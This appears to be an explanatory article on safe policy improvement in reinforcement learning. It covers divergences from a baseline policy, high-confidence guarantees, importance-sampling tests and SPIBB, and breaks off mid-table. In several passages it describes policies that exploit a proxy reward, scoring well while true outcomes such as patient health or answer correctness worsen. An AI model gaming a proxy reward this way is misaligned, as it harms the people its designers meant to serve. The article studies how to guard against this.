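# Safe policy improvement and regularization toward a baseline policy

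## Baseline policies, distance between policies, and what "no worse" means

Safe policy improvement is the problem of changing a decision rule that people already trust so that the new rule performs no worse than the old one. The trusted rule might be a formula for dosing a drug, a company's rule for choosing which advertisement a visitor sees, or a chat model that already answers acceptably. Data or a training method could yield a better rule, but there is good reason to fear that the new rule will do worse in use. Most remedies keep the new rule close to the old one by some measure, which is called regularization toward a baseline policy. Both ideas come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to learn which actions to take.

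Insulin dosing makes a convenient running case. A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before a meal, and a bolus calculator works out how much. The calculator is a *policy*, written $\pi$: a rule that gives the probability of each action (a dose) in each situation (the current blood sugar and the coming meal). Rewards are numbers that are higher when things go well, and the *return* $J(\pi)$ is the total reward to expect from following the policy:

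$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the discounted total to the range of a single reward, and some authors leave it out.

The calculator the patient uses today is the *baseline policy*, $\pi_0$. Its past readings, doses and outcomes form the *logged data*, a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards. With a chat model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the baseline is called the *reference policy*.

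The *true reward* $R$ is what the designer wants maximized, but usually nobody can observe it during training. Training instead optimizes a *proxy reward* $R + X$, where $X$ is an error. Where the difference matters, a subscript on the return shows which reward it counts, as in $J_R$ or $J_{R+X}$.

### Too little data and the wrong reward

A new policy can disappoint for two quite different reasons, and insulin dosing happens to supply an experiment on each.

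In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, started from an initial bolus calculator, logged its results on a simulated patient, and used a standard learning algorithm to search for a better policy. The algorithm estimated every candidate's return from the log and chose the candidate with the highest estimate. The reward penalized low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma and death. Yet over 200 trials the algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. In some of those trials the return fell too, so the weights in the reward were not the only problem. When the log is short, a candidate may have the highest estimate by chance. This is *data error*, which occurs when the log has too little data to show what an action is worth, and which more data corrects. A second algorithm changed the calculator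 only once it had high confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. It did not make low blood sugar more common in any trial, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also trained a policy to give insulin to simulated patients. Their true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy emphasized saving money on insulin. A policy trained on the proxy without regularization ended with a true return of about −599,000, against −72,600 for the baseline. This failure came from *reward error*, the mismatch between the proxy and the true reward. The policy could keep practising in the simulator, but more data with the same proxy would only have made its estimate of the proxy more precise.

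The two can look the same from the outside, because both produce a policy with an excellent score and bad results. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-n, which draws n responses from a reference language model and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average score of the chosen response kept rising with n, while the share of correct answers could peak and then fall. They computed accuracy from 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 problems, so bad luck in sampling is a poor explanation for the fall, and the scoring model was rewarding something other than correctness.

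Both errors do the most harm where the new policy does things the baseline seldom did. The log has the least data there, and a proxy designed around ordinary behavior has been checked least there. For this reason, staying near the baseline appears as a remedy in both literatures, and it is easy to mistake a guarantee against one error for a guarantee against the other.

### Measuring distance from the baseline

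All the usual measures start from the *probability ratio*, $w = \pi(a \mid s)/\pi_0(a \mid s)$, which is how many times more likely the new policy makes an action $a$ in situation $s$ than the baseline does. They differ in how they average it. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) averages its logarithm under the new policy, the *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, and the *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha$ averages a power of it:

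$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln w],\qquad \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]-1,\qquad D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[w^{\alpha-1}\big].$$

With natural logarithms, KL and Rényi divergence are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. KL, Rényi and $\chi^2$ divergence are all zero when the policies agree. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, relate the three through the order of the Rényi divergence. At order 1, taken as a limit, Rényi divergence is KL. At order 2 it is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, and at order infinity it is the logarithm of the largest ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order grows, so KL is the most lenient of these measures.

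If a baseline picks uniformly among ten answers and a new policy always picks the same one, that answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 1, a ratio of 10. The KL divergence is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, and the chi-squared divergence is $10 - 1 = 9$. The Rényi divergence is also 2.30 nats for every order, because the ratio is 10 for the only answer the new policy gives.

That agreement is specific to the example. A second policy might behave like the baseline 99% of the time and otherwise give one particular response that the baseline produces once in a million tries.

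| New policy | Largest ratio | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 | Chi-squared | Rényi, order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same one of ten equally likely answers | 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 9 | 2.30 |
| A one-in-a-million response 1% of the time | 10,000 | 0.08 | 4.6 | 100 | 9.2 |

The second policy is very close to the baseline in KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence is about eleven times that of the policy that gave up nine of its ten answers. Which measure is more appropriate depends on how bad the one strange response can be, or how much the proxy can overrate it. If the proxy overrates it hugely, as heavy-tailed errors allow, a policy only 0.08 nats from the baseline can gain a lot of proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward.

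These formulas compare actions in one situation at a time. For a chat model that gives a single response nothing more is needed, but a dosing policy changes the situations it will meet tomorrow. The *occupancy measure* accounts for this. It records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, with later steps discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

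The return is the average reward under this distribution, and the same divergences apply to it, with $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}$ as the ratio. Comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities makes a large difference in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the baseline in any given situation. Each action stays close to the baseline's, but the small shortfalls add up, and the patient's typical blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on action probabilities, at its best setting, left the true return at −73,400, marginally below the baseline. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures raised it to −47,600, not far from the −43,400 achieved by training on the true reward.

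### Three forms of guarantee

People who claim that a new policy is "no worse" may be claiming any of three things. The commonest is a high-probability bound over data sets, which Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state in the standard way:

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_0)-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The *slack* $\zeta$ is how much worse than the baseline the new policy may be, and the *failure probability* $\delta$ is how often the method may exceed that limit. A method that reports "safe policy improvement" with a positive $\zeta$ therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement. A smaller slack also requires more data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) starts from a bound in which halving $\zeta$ quadruples the number of times each action must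 appear in the log. Reducing $\delta$ requires far less additional data because the bound depends on it only logarithmically.

The probability in a safety guarantee can be over the data or over possible environments. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm safe if the chance that it returns a policy below a chosen level of performance is at most $\delta$. This probability is over the data, since another month of logging would have produced a different log and perhaps a different policy. They point out that calling one particular policy safe states a belief given the observed data, because the policy itself is either good enough or it isn't. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, which keeps the log fixed and takes the probability over the environments that could have produced it.

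The data-set version is easy to check when one can generate many logs. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports a "mistake rate", the share of runs that return a policy worse than the baseline. Over more than 2,000 synthetic repetitions, its cautious learner had a mistake rate of at most 0.05. With 500 samples or fewer, a learner that simply chose the policy with the highest estimated value did better. From 1,000 samples on, the cautious learner found improvements more often than its rivals.

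Such bounds depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. The future must resemble the period when the log was collected. The failure probability $\delta$ applies to a single use of the method. Over $k$ repeated updates, the proven limit is only $\min\{1, k\delta\}$ (Thomas, 2017, *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*), which at $\delta = 0.05$ reaches 1 after twenty updates and so guarantees nothing. The return in the inequality is also computed from whatever reward the log contains. If that reward is a proxy, the new policy is guaranteed to be no worse only as measured by the proxy, and the bound doesn't protect against errors in it. The best-of-n method of Schweisthal and colleagues avoids this problem because its log records the outcome people care about, such as whether the answer was correct, separately from the score that selects responses. The method picks the n with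 the highest lower confidence bound on improvement in that outcome, and returns to n = 1, the plain reference model, when no bound is above zero. Its guarantee holds in the limit of a large log.

A bound on one training update is a different kind of statement. The baseline here is the current policy, and it moves with every step. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove, for a return without the factor $1-\gamma$, that

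$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L$ estimates the new policy's return by using its choice of actions but assuming that situations come up as often as under the old policy. The KL term, whose average is taken under the old policy this time, accounts for the error from that assumption. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's usual behavior in that situation, and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. When the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side equals the old return, so any update that raises the right-hand side above that value also raises the return.

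The proof assumes that every advantage is known exactly, which rules out data error, and it takes the reward as given. It covers only the narrower risk that a step goes too far for its own predictions to hold. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$, so large that an algorithm that respected it would barely change the policy. The practical algorithm instead estimates advantages from samples and limits the average KL to a chosen value, so Schulman and colleagues report only that it tends to improve at each step. *Deep SPI* (2025) proves improvement and convergence for updates that keep the smallest and largest probability ratios within limits, when the numbers of situations and actions are finite.

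Reward error needs a lower bound on the true reward, and no such bound is possible without assuming something about the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r > 0$ over the situations and actions the baseline visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward compatible with that assumption and get

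$$J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)\ \ge\ r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})-g^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the gain in proxy return, in standard deviations of the proxy under the baseline, and the left side is in standard deviations of the true reward. In the example with ten answers, chi-squared is 9. If the chosen answer scores two standard deviations above average on the proxy, then with $r = 0.8$ the bound is $1.6 - 0.6\sqrt{5} \approx 0.26$, a certified improvement. With $r = 0.6$ it is about −0.59, and the policy might be worse than picking at random. The break-even correlation is about 0.75. The earlier bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is lower than this one but turns positive at the same correlation.

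The main weakness of the inequality is that $r$ is a correlation with a reward nobody observes, so it has to be estimated from a sample of trusted judgments or assumed. The new policy must also keep to situations and actions that the baseline sometimes reaches. Liu and colleagues note that outside these, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward, which can be arbitrarily bad. The inequality also uses exact averages, so estimating them from data adds further error.

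A bare penalty is a lesser thing than any of these. The usual recipe for language models maximizes

$$J_{R+X}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where the *penalty strength* $\beta$ is the price in reward for each nat of divergence. The baseline pays no penalty, so the best policy under this objective must gain at least $\beta$ times its KL in proxy return. It follows that the proxy return cannot fall below the baseline's, and that the KL cannot exceed the proxy gain divided by $\beta$. About $J_R$ nothing follows at all: the whole gain can sit in $X$ while the true return drops. Laidlaw and colleagues grant that the recipe seems to work well in practice for language models, and say plainly that it lacks theoretical guarantees. Their own method is a penalty as well. It differs in that its strength comes out of a bound, given $r$, so whoever believes the assumption about the proxy can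 check whether the bound is positive.

### What a guarantee about averages omits

Even a guarantee that used the true reward and had no slack or failure probability would still concern $J$, which is an average. If a new bolus calculator earns one unit of reward more than the baseline on 364 days and 300 less on the remaining day, it comes out 64 units ahead over the year, even though the patient may fall into a coma on that one day. An enormous penalty for comas would change the total, but the guarantee would then protect against comas only because the reward penalizes them.

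Worst-case results do not always reveal a policy's small chance of disaster. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets, trained a policy on each, and reported the average over the worst 1% of runs as well as the overall mean. The worst 1% average is a good test for unlucky data sets. But each run's score is an expected return, so a policy with a small chance of disaster can do well on both figures.

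Some methods add a separate constraint on harm. Thomas and colleagues did so in the diabetes experiment because earlier guarantees covered only a fall in the main objective. Their constraint also bounds an average, the expected prevalence of low blood sugar. Galesloot and colleagues go further and remove actions whose worst-case probability of ending in an unsafe state is too high, which requires knowing beforehand which states are unsafe.

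They also point out how much depends on the baseline. SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues that copies the baseline wherever data are thin, assumes that the baseline is safe to copy. A policy that is "no worse" than a harmful baseline can still be harmful. If today's calculator causes low blood sugar one night a week, a replacement that does exactly the same satisfies the inequality with $\zeta = 0$.

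## Testing a new policy on logged data before it replaces the baseline

The most direct check on a new policy is to estimate its return before anyone uses it, and to keep the baseline unless that estimate exceeds the baseline's return by a safe margin. This is difficult because the log contains only what happened under the baseline. For example, if a patient has never followed a new bolus calculator, the log has no record of how its doses turn out.

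*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute a lower bound on one policy's return from data that another policy collected. Thomas and colleagues built a full procedure around that bound in a companion paper the same year. The procedure works on *episodes*, each a run of decisions from start to finish, such as one day of meals and doses.

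1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Estimate the candidate's return from each test episode by importance sampling, which reweights what happened under the baseline.
4. Turn these estimates into a lower bound on the return that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
5. Adopt the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline's return. Otherwise output "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

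The data are split because a bad policy can pass the test with probability up to $\delta$. If two bad policies were tested on the same data, the chance that at least one passed could be $2\delta$, and a search may go through thousands. Here only one candidate is evaluated on the test set, so the guarantee holds however that candidate was found. Any learning algorithm can supply it, including pessimistic ones that value each action at the low end of the range consistent with the data. A poor search reduces the improvement over the baseline, but the probability of accepting a bad policy is still at most $\delta$.

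When data are scarce, Thomas and colleagues search only among mixtures $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_0$, and choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation within the training set. At $\alpha=0.5$, an action that the baseline takes 40% of the time can be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. They stay near the baseline to prevent overfitting. On mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, this restriction cut the number of episodes needed for a certified improvement from 900 to 400.

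### Estimating the return by importance sampling

Suppose the baseline gives a standard dose on 90% of days and a larger dose on 10%, while the candidate would give each on half the days. The larger dose is then 5 times as common under the candidate, and the standard dose 0.56 times as common. Importance sampling counts each logged day in that proportion. If a log of 100 days has ten larger-dose days with an average return of 0.8 and ninety standard days with an average of 0.6, the estimate is

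$$\frac{10\times 5\times 0.8+90\times 0.556\times 0.6}{100}=0.70,$$

which is what an even mix of the two doses would earn.

The same idea works for sequences of decisions. Let $\tau$ be an episode of $T$ steps and $G(\tau)$ its return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its probability under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

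The factors $p$ and $P$ describe the patient and have nothing to do with the calculator, so they cancel when one divides the probability under the candidate by the probability under the baseline. What remains is the *importance weight*, a product of the probability ratios at each step:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_0)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

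The estimate from one episode is $w(\tau)G(\tau)$. Averaged over the episodes that the baseline produces, it equals the candidate's return exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[wG]=\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi_0)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_0)}\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)\,G(\tau)=J(\pi).$$

So the estimate requires no model of the patient, and it is unbiased unless the candidate takes actions that the baseline never takes. Episodes with those actions are missing from the logged data, so the estimate leaves out their returns. Because returns on this scale are never negative, the estimate is then too low on average, but the lower bound stays valid.

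### How many episodes a bound needs

*Hoeffding's inequality* is the simplest way to get from an average to a lower bound. If $n$ independent estimates all lie between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_iG_i-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Reducing the last term to a margin $m$ takes $n=b^2\ln(1/\delta)/(2m^2)$ episodes. For unweighted returns between 0 and 1, with $\delta=0.05$ and $m=0.05$, that is about 600 episodes. If the weights can reach 10, then $b=10$ and $n$ rises to about 60,000, because it grows with the square of $b$.

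Importance weights multiply across steps, so long episodes require far more data. A ratio of only 1.2 per step compounds to about 9,100 after 50 steps, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires some 50 billion episodes.

That number is large mostly because the inequality uses only the range. Suppose the 1.2 arises because the candidate chooses between two actions 60–40 where the baseline chooses 50–50. An episode then has a weight of 9,100 only if all fifty choices are the action the candidate favors, which happens about once in $10^{15}$ episodes under the baseline. The variance of the weight equals the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions over episodes, which is only $1.04^{50}-1\approx 6.1$ here. If the average of the weighted returns were close to normally distributed, fewer than 8,000 episodes would give the same margin. But the variance also grows exponentially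 with the length of the episode, reaching about 2,550 at 200 steps, and a better inequality can't reduce it.

### Getting by with less data

Thomas and colleagues compared several bounds on 100,000 mountain-car episodes of 20 steps each. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest possible one was over a billion, while the largest in the data was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is useless for a quantity that can't be negative. An *empirical Bernstein* bound, which uses the sample variance and so depends less on the range, still gave −129,703. Their own bound gave 0.154. It replaces each weighted return by $Y_i=\min\{w_iG_i,\,c\}$ before applying the Bernstein bound:

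$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(Y)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Clipping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the return. The best threshold in this example was around 100. The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the method sets aside 5% of the episodes to choose it.

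Other remedies change the estimate itself, or accept an approximate bound.

| Remedy | How it works | Bias or assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Caps each weighted return at $c$ | Estimate too low on average; the bound stays valid |
| Per-decision weights | Weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step | No bias, but the last reward still carries the whole product |
| Weighted importance sampling | Divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes | Pulled toward the baseline's return when the log is short |
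| Model-based estimate | Predicts the candidate's rewards with a fitted model | A wrong model gives a wrong answer, however long the log |
| Doubly robust estimate | Adds a weighted correction for the model's errors | No bias if the action probabilities are known; large weights remain in the correction |
| t-test or bootstrap | Approximates how the average varies between logs | Failure rate may exceed $\delta$, above all in short logs |

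Thomas and colleagues use weighted importance sampling only to rank candidates, where its bias can't weaken the guarantee. For the test, they offer the clipped bound, a t-test (which treats the average as normally distributed) and a bootstrap (which resamples the log). They tried all three on artificial data with a long upper tail, allowing an error rate of 5%. The clipped bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, a sign that it is far too cautious. The bootstrap's error rate was about 5% at every sample size, while the t-test's started well below 5% and rose toward it as the samples grew.

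A model-based estimate is tempting because its answers are so precise. For a single decision with situation $s$, action $a$ and reward $r$, the doubly robust estimate starts from the prediction $\hat q$ of such a model and then uses the log to correct it:

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Schweisthal and colleagues tested how much the correction improves value estimates for best-of-n policies, using synthetic data and a deliberately flawed reward model. For best-of-256, the model-based estimate was off by 0.369, and its 95% confidence interval, only 0.004 wide, never contained the true value. The doubly robust estimate was off by 0.003, and its interval, 0.455 wide, contained the true value 94% of the time. Plain importance weighting gave a narrower interval, 0.377 wide, but it contained the true value only 89%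 of the time. On real mathematics problems, however, the intervals from importance weighting were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones.

### The same test for other constraints

Nothing in the procedure requires the tested quantity to be the return. In 2019 Thomas and colleagues turned it into a general framework, which they called *Seldonian* after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when behavior is unacceptable, and the designer must supply a learning algorithm $a$ that, given data $D$, satisfies

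$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

With $g(\pi)=J(\pi_0)-J(\pi)$, this is the earlier test on the return. In the diabetes experiment, $g$ was the increase in low blood sugar relative to the initial calculator. A user can impose several constraints, each with its own $\delta$, but the chance of violating at least one can be as high as the sum of the $\delta$ values, which is 0.10 for two constraints at 0.05.

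The framework also applies to prediction. Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated the men's grades and underestimated the women's. The Seldonian version kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of approximately 95%. The probability is approximate because this version, like the diabetes algorithm, relied on the normal approximation. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms quasi-Seldonian.

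A separate constraint gives some protection against errors in the reward as well as in the data. If the reward puts too little weight on low blood sugar, a test that measures low blood sugar directly will still detect an increase. The constraint doesn't protect against harms that nobody wrote a constraint for, and Thomas and colleagues say their framework doesn't address these.

### Falling back on the baseline case by case

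All of these tests accept or reject a candidate whole. A candidate that clearly helps some patients and guesses for the rest may fail because of the guesses. *Policy Learning with Abstention* lets the baseline decide the doubtful cases, in problems with a choice between two treatments. (SPIBB does something similar for sequences of decisions.)

The learner finds the policy with the highest estimated value and collects the others whose estimates are too close to tell apart from it. It then combines the top policy with one of these to form a policy that abstains wherever the two disagree. A small bonus for abstaining controls how often this policy abstains. The baseline chooses the action in those cases, and the learner tests the resulting policy on held-out data. In the experiments, the learner tried five bonuses between 0 and 0.2 and returned the first policy that passed. To allow for five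 attempts, it tested each at $\delta/5$, which raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.33 standard errors.

The test bounds the difference between the candidate's return and the baseline's. Patients for whom both policies choose the same treatment cancel out of this difference and add no noise, so it is easier to certify a candidate that departs from the baseline only where the evidence is good. The 2015 experiments instead compared the candidate's lower bound with an estimate of the baseline's return, and treated that estimate as exact.

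The other methods in the comparison were the clipped and t-test versions of the 2015 procedure, and a learner that never abstained and tested the policy with the highest estimated value. The logs had between 200 and 5,000 patients. The abstaining learner stayed within the 5% error rate, and with 1,000 or more patients it found improvements most often and had the largest average gain. The result is little evidence of how it would perform on the long episodes for which Thomas and colleagues designed their tests, since each synthetic patient received one treatment and the learner was given the probabilities used to assign it. The method doesn't yet handle a continuous choice such as an insulin dose.

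### How the test goes wrong

People who have collected a test set want to use it more than once. Thomas and colleagues did so in the version of their method that they recommend for repeated updates. In that version, earlier test results influence which candidate comes next, so the old episodes no longer give unbiased estimates of that candidate's return. Thomas and colleagues accepted this because a growing test set allows much tighter bounds, and because they expected the conservatism of the clipped bound to outweigh the bias.

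That judgment applies to one setting, and heavier reuse of the same data can do real damage. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest land. The same 2,000 examples decided every round. The worst case was a search that kept whatever scored best, where 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on fresh data. Dividing a failure probability of 0.05 equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons eliminated these false acceptances, but only 1.3 changes per run then passed, and accuracy rose by 2.35 percentage points. Sun and colleagues' own method gained 7.02 points, also without a false acceptance. It returns only a pass or fail to the search, and divides the failure probability over every sequence of decisions that could have occurred.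 It likely gained more partly because it allots more of the failure probability to early rounds, with 50 times as much per comparison in the first round as the equal division. Since the equal division also had no false acceptances, the experiment doesn't show that adapting to earlier results adds to the harm from testing many times.

The weights require the baseline's action probabilities, $\pi_0(a\mid s)$, which many logs omit, especially when people made the decisions. If the log implies that the baseline took an action 5% of the time when the true figure was 10%, every episode with that action gets twice the weight it should. The doubly robust estimate is less sensitive to such mistakes because its bias depends on the product of the errors in the probabilities and the reward model. *Policy Learning with Abstention* shows that each error then only needs to shrink about as fast as $n^{-1/4}$,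 much slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ needed without the correction. This still assumes that the log includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. The assumption fails if, for example, a doctor gave larger doses to patients who looked unwell and the log doesn't record how they looked.

Best-of-n is an exception because weighting a response doesn't require knowing its probability, which companies that rent a language model often can't see. The weight depends only on how the response's score ranks among the reference model's responses. If a fraction $F$ of them score lower, and ties are negligible, the weight is $nF^{n-1}$. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the weight by drawing more responses and counting how many score lower.

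The cancellation in importance sampling assumes that $p$ and $P$ will be the same when the new policy is used as they were in the log. If a patient takes up running, for example, the bound may no longer apply to them. Thomas and colleagues note that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day for this reason, and that when the environment drifts, the t-test's normality assumption may cause less error than the assumption that the environment is fixed. For limited changes, *Policy Learning with Abstention* proves that if average outcomes may shift by up to $\alpha$, maximizing the worst case is equivalent to adding a bonus of $\alpha/2$ for abstaining, which here means choosing between the treatments at random. Someone has to set $\alpha$ beforehand, and it can't be determined from the log.

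An algorithm that always returned the baseline would have an error rate of zero, so an error rate means little without the rate at which the algorithm accepts new policies. With 50 mountain-car episodes, the clipped version never changed the policy in 100 trials. The advertising study in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* shows how much data a test can need before it accepts a better policy. In a simulator built from a company's website data, a new policy raised the expected number of clicks per visitor from 0.0765 to 0.086, or 12%. The 95% lower bound on its performance didn't pass the baseline until two million episodes, when it was 0.077, an improvement of less than 1%. Five million episodes raised the bound to 0.0803. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day and could collect two million episodes in a week or two, but a patient who generates one episode a day would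 need over 5,000 years. The diabetes experiment needed only one to five months of data, so the amount required depends greatly on the problem and on how far the new policy departs from the baseline.

So a rejection is weak evidence against a candidate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, advises looking at the whole confidence interval. A narrow interval above the baseline's return suggests deployment is safe, while a wide one means the data can't support a confident claim. If a rejected candidate's interval reaches far above the baseline's return, collecting more data may be worthwhile, but if the whole interval lies below it, the candidate is worse.

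## Copying the baseline where the data are thin

An algorithm can limit risk while searching for a new policy as well as in the test that follows. To do so, it builds a model of the environment from the log and lets the new policy depart from the baseline only where that model is reliable.

### Robust baseline regret

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, stated this goal exactly. Their model takes its transition probabilities from the frequencies in the log and treats the rewards as known. For each action $a$ in each situation $s$, they also compute a margin $e(s,a)$, the largest plausible total error in those probabilities. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ as the number of visits $N(s,a)$ grows. All environments within the margins form a set $\Xi$, which contains the true environment with probability at least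 $1-\delta$. With $J(\pi;M)$ for the return in environment $M$, they look for the policy

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\Xi}\big[J(\pi;M)-J(\pi_0;M)\big].$$

Regret is how far a policy falls short of an alternative, here the baseline, and $\pi_S$ minimizes the worst-case regret over the environments in $\Xi$. The baseline has zero regret against itself in every environment, so the worst-case regret of $\pi_S$ is never positive. If the true environment is in $\Xi$, then $\pi_S$ can't be worse than the baseline, and the slack is zero.

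Both returns in the formula refer to the same environment, which makes the criterion much less conservative than comparing two separate bounds. Petrik and colleagues give an example where a new policy earns one unit more than the baseline in a well-understood situation, after which both policies face the same uncertain situation, worth either 10 or −10. The new policy earns 11 or −9 in total, and the baseline earns 10 or −10. A test that compares the new policy's worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (10) rejects the new policy. Subtracting the returns within each environment gives a gain of one in both cases.

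The solution may also have to randomize. Suppose there are two possible environments. One action gains a unit over the baseline in the first and nothing in the second, and another gains nothing in the first and a unit in the second. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected gain of half a unit.

Maximizing the worst-case difference between the new policy's return and the baseline's is NP-hard. Maximizing the worst-case return of a single policy is tractable because an imaginary adversary can work backward and, for each action in each situation, independently pick the transitions that lead to the least valuable next situations. With a difference of two returns, the adversary can't make these choices independently, because the same transitions apply to both policies. For example, making low blood sugar more likely after a certain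 dose hurts the new policy, but it may hurt the baseline just as much if the baseline reaches the same situation by another route. Whether that choice reduces the new policy's advantage therefore depends on the adversary's choices elsewhere.

Petrik and colleagues prove hardness by encoding Boolean satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. In their construction, the adversary's transitions in certain states represent the variables' values, and the difference in returns reaches its minimum of −2 only if those values satisfy every clause. An efficient algorithm for finding the worst environment, even for one fixed new policy, would therefore solve satisfiability efficiently, which few researchers think possible.

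The problem is tractable if the designer knows exactly what follows the baseline's own actions, because the baseline's return is then the same in every environment in $\Xi$ and only the new policy's worst case remains to be maximized. The practical algorithm of Petrik and colleagues assumes this knowledge because the baseline usually generated the data. In a simulation of customers moving through a website, the algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, when plain optimization in the model could do much worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes every action with some probability, the assumption removes all the margins and the algorithm becomes plain optimization.

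### SPIBB, step by step

Laroche and colleagues proposed safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which gives up the exact optimum for a rule simple enough to apply by hand.

1. Count how often each action appears in the log in each situation.
2. Mark as thin every action that appears fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in that situation.
3. Build a model from the log's frequencies, and start with the baseline as the current policy.
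4. Use the model to compute the value of each action if the current policy takes over afterwards.
5. In each situation, copy the baseline's probabilities for the thin actions, and give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest value.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a bolus calculator chooses among four doses in one situation, which occurs 40 times in the log. Doses A and D each appear fewer times than the threshold $N_\wedge = 10$, so their data are thin. With the baseline probabilities and values from Laroche and colleagues' illustration, step 5 gives the following.

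| | Dose A | Dose B | Dose C | Dose D | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times in the log | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 | |
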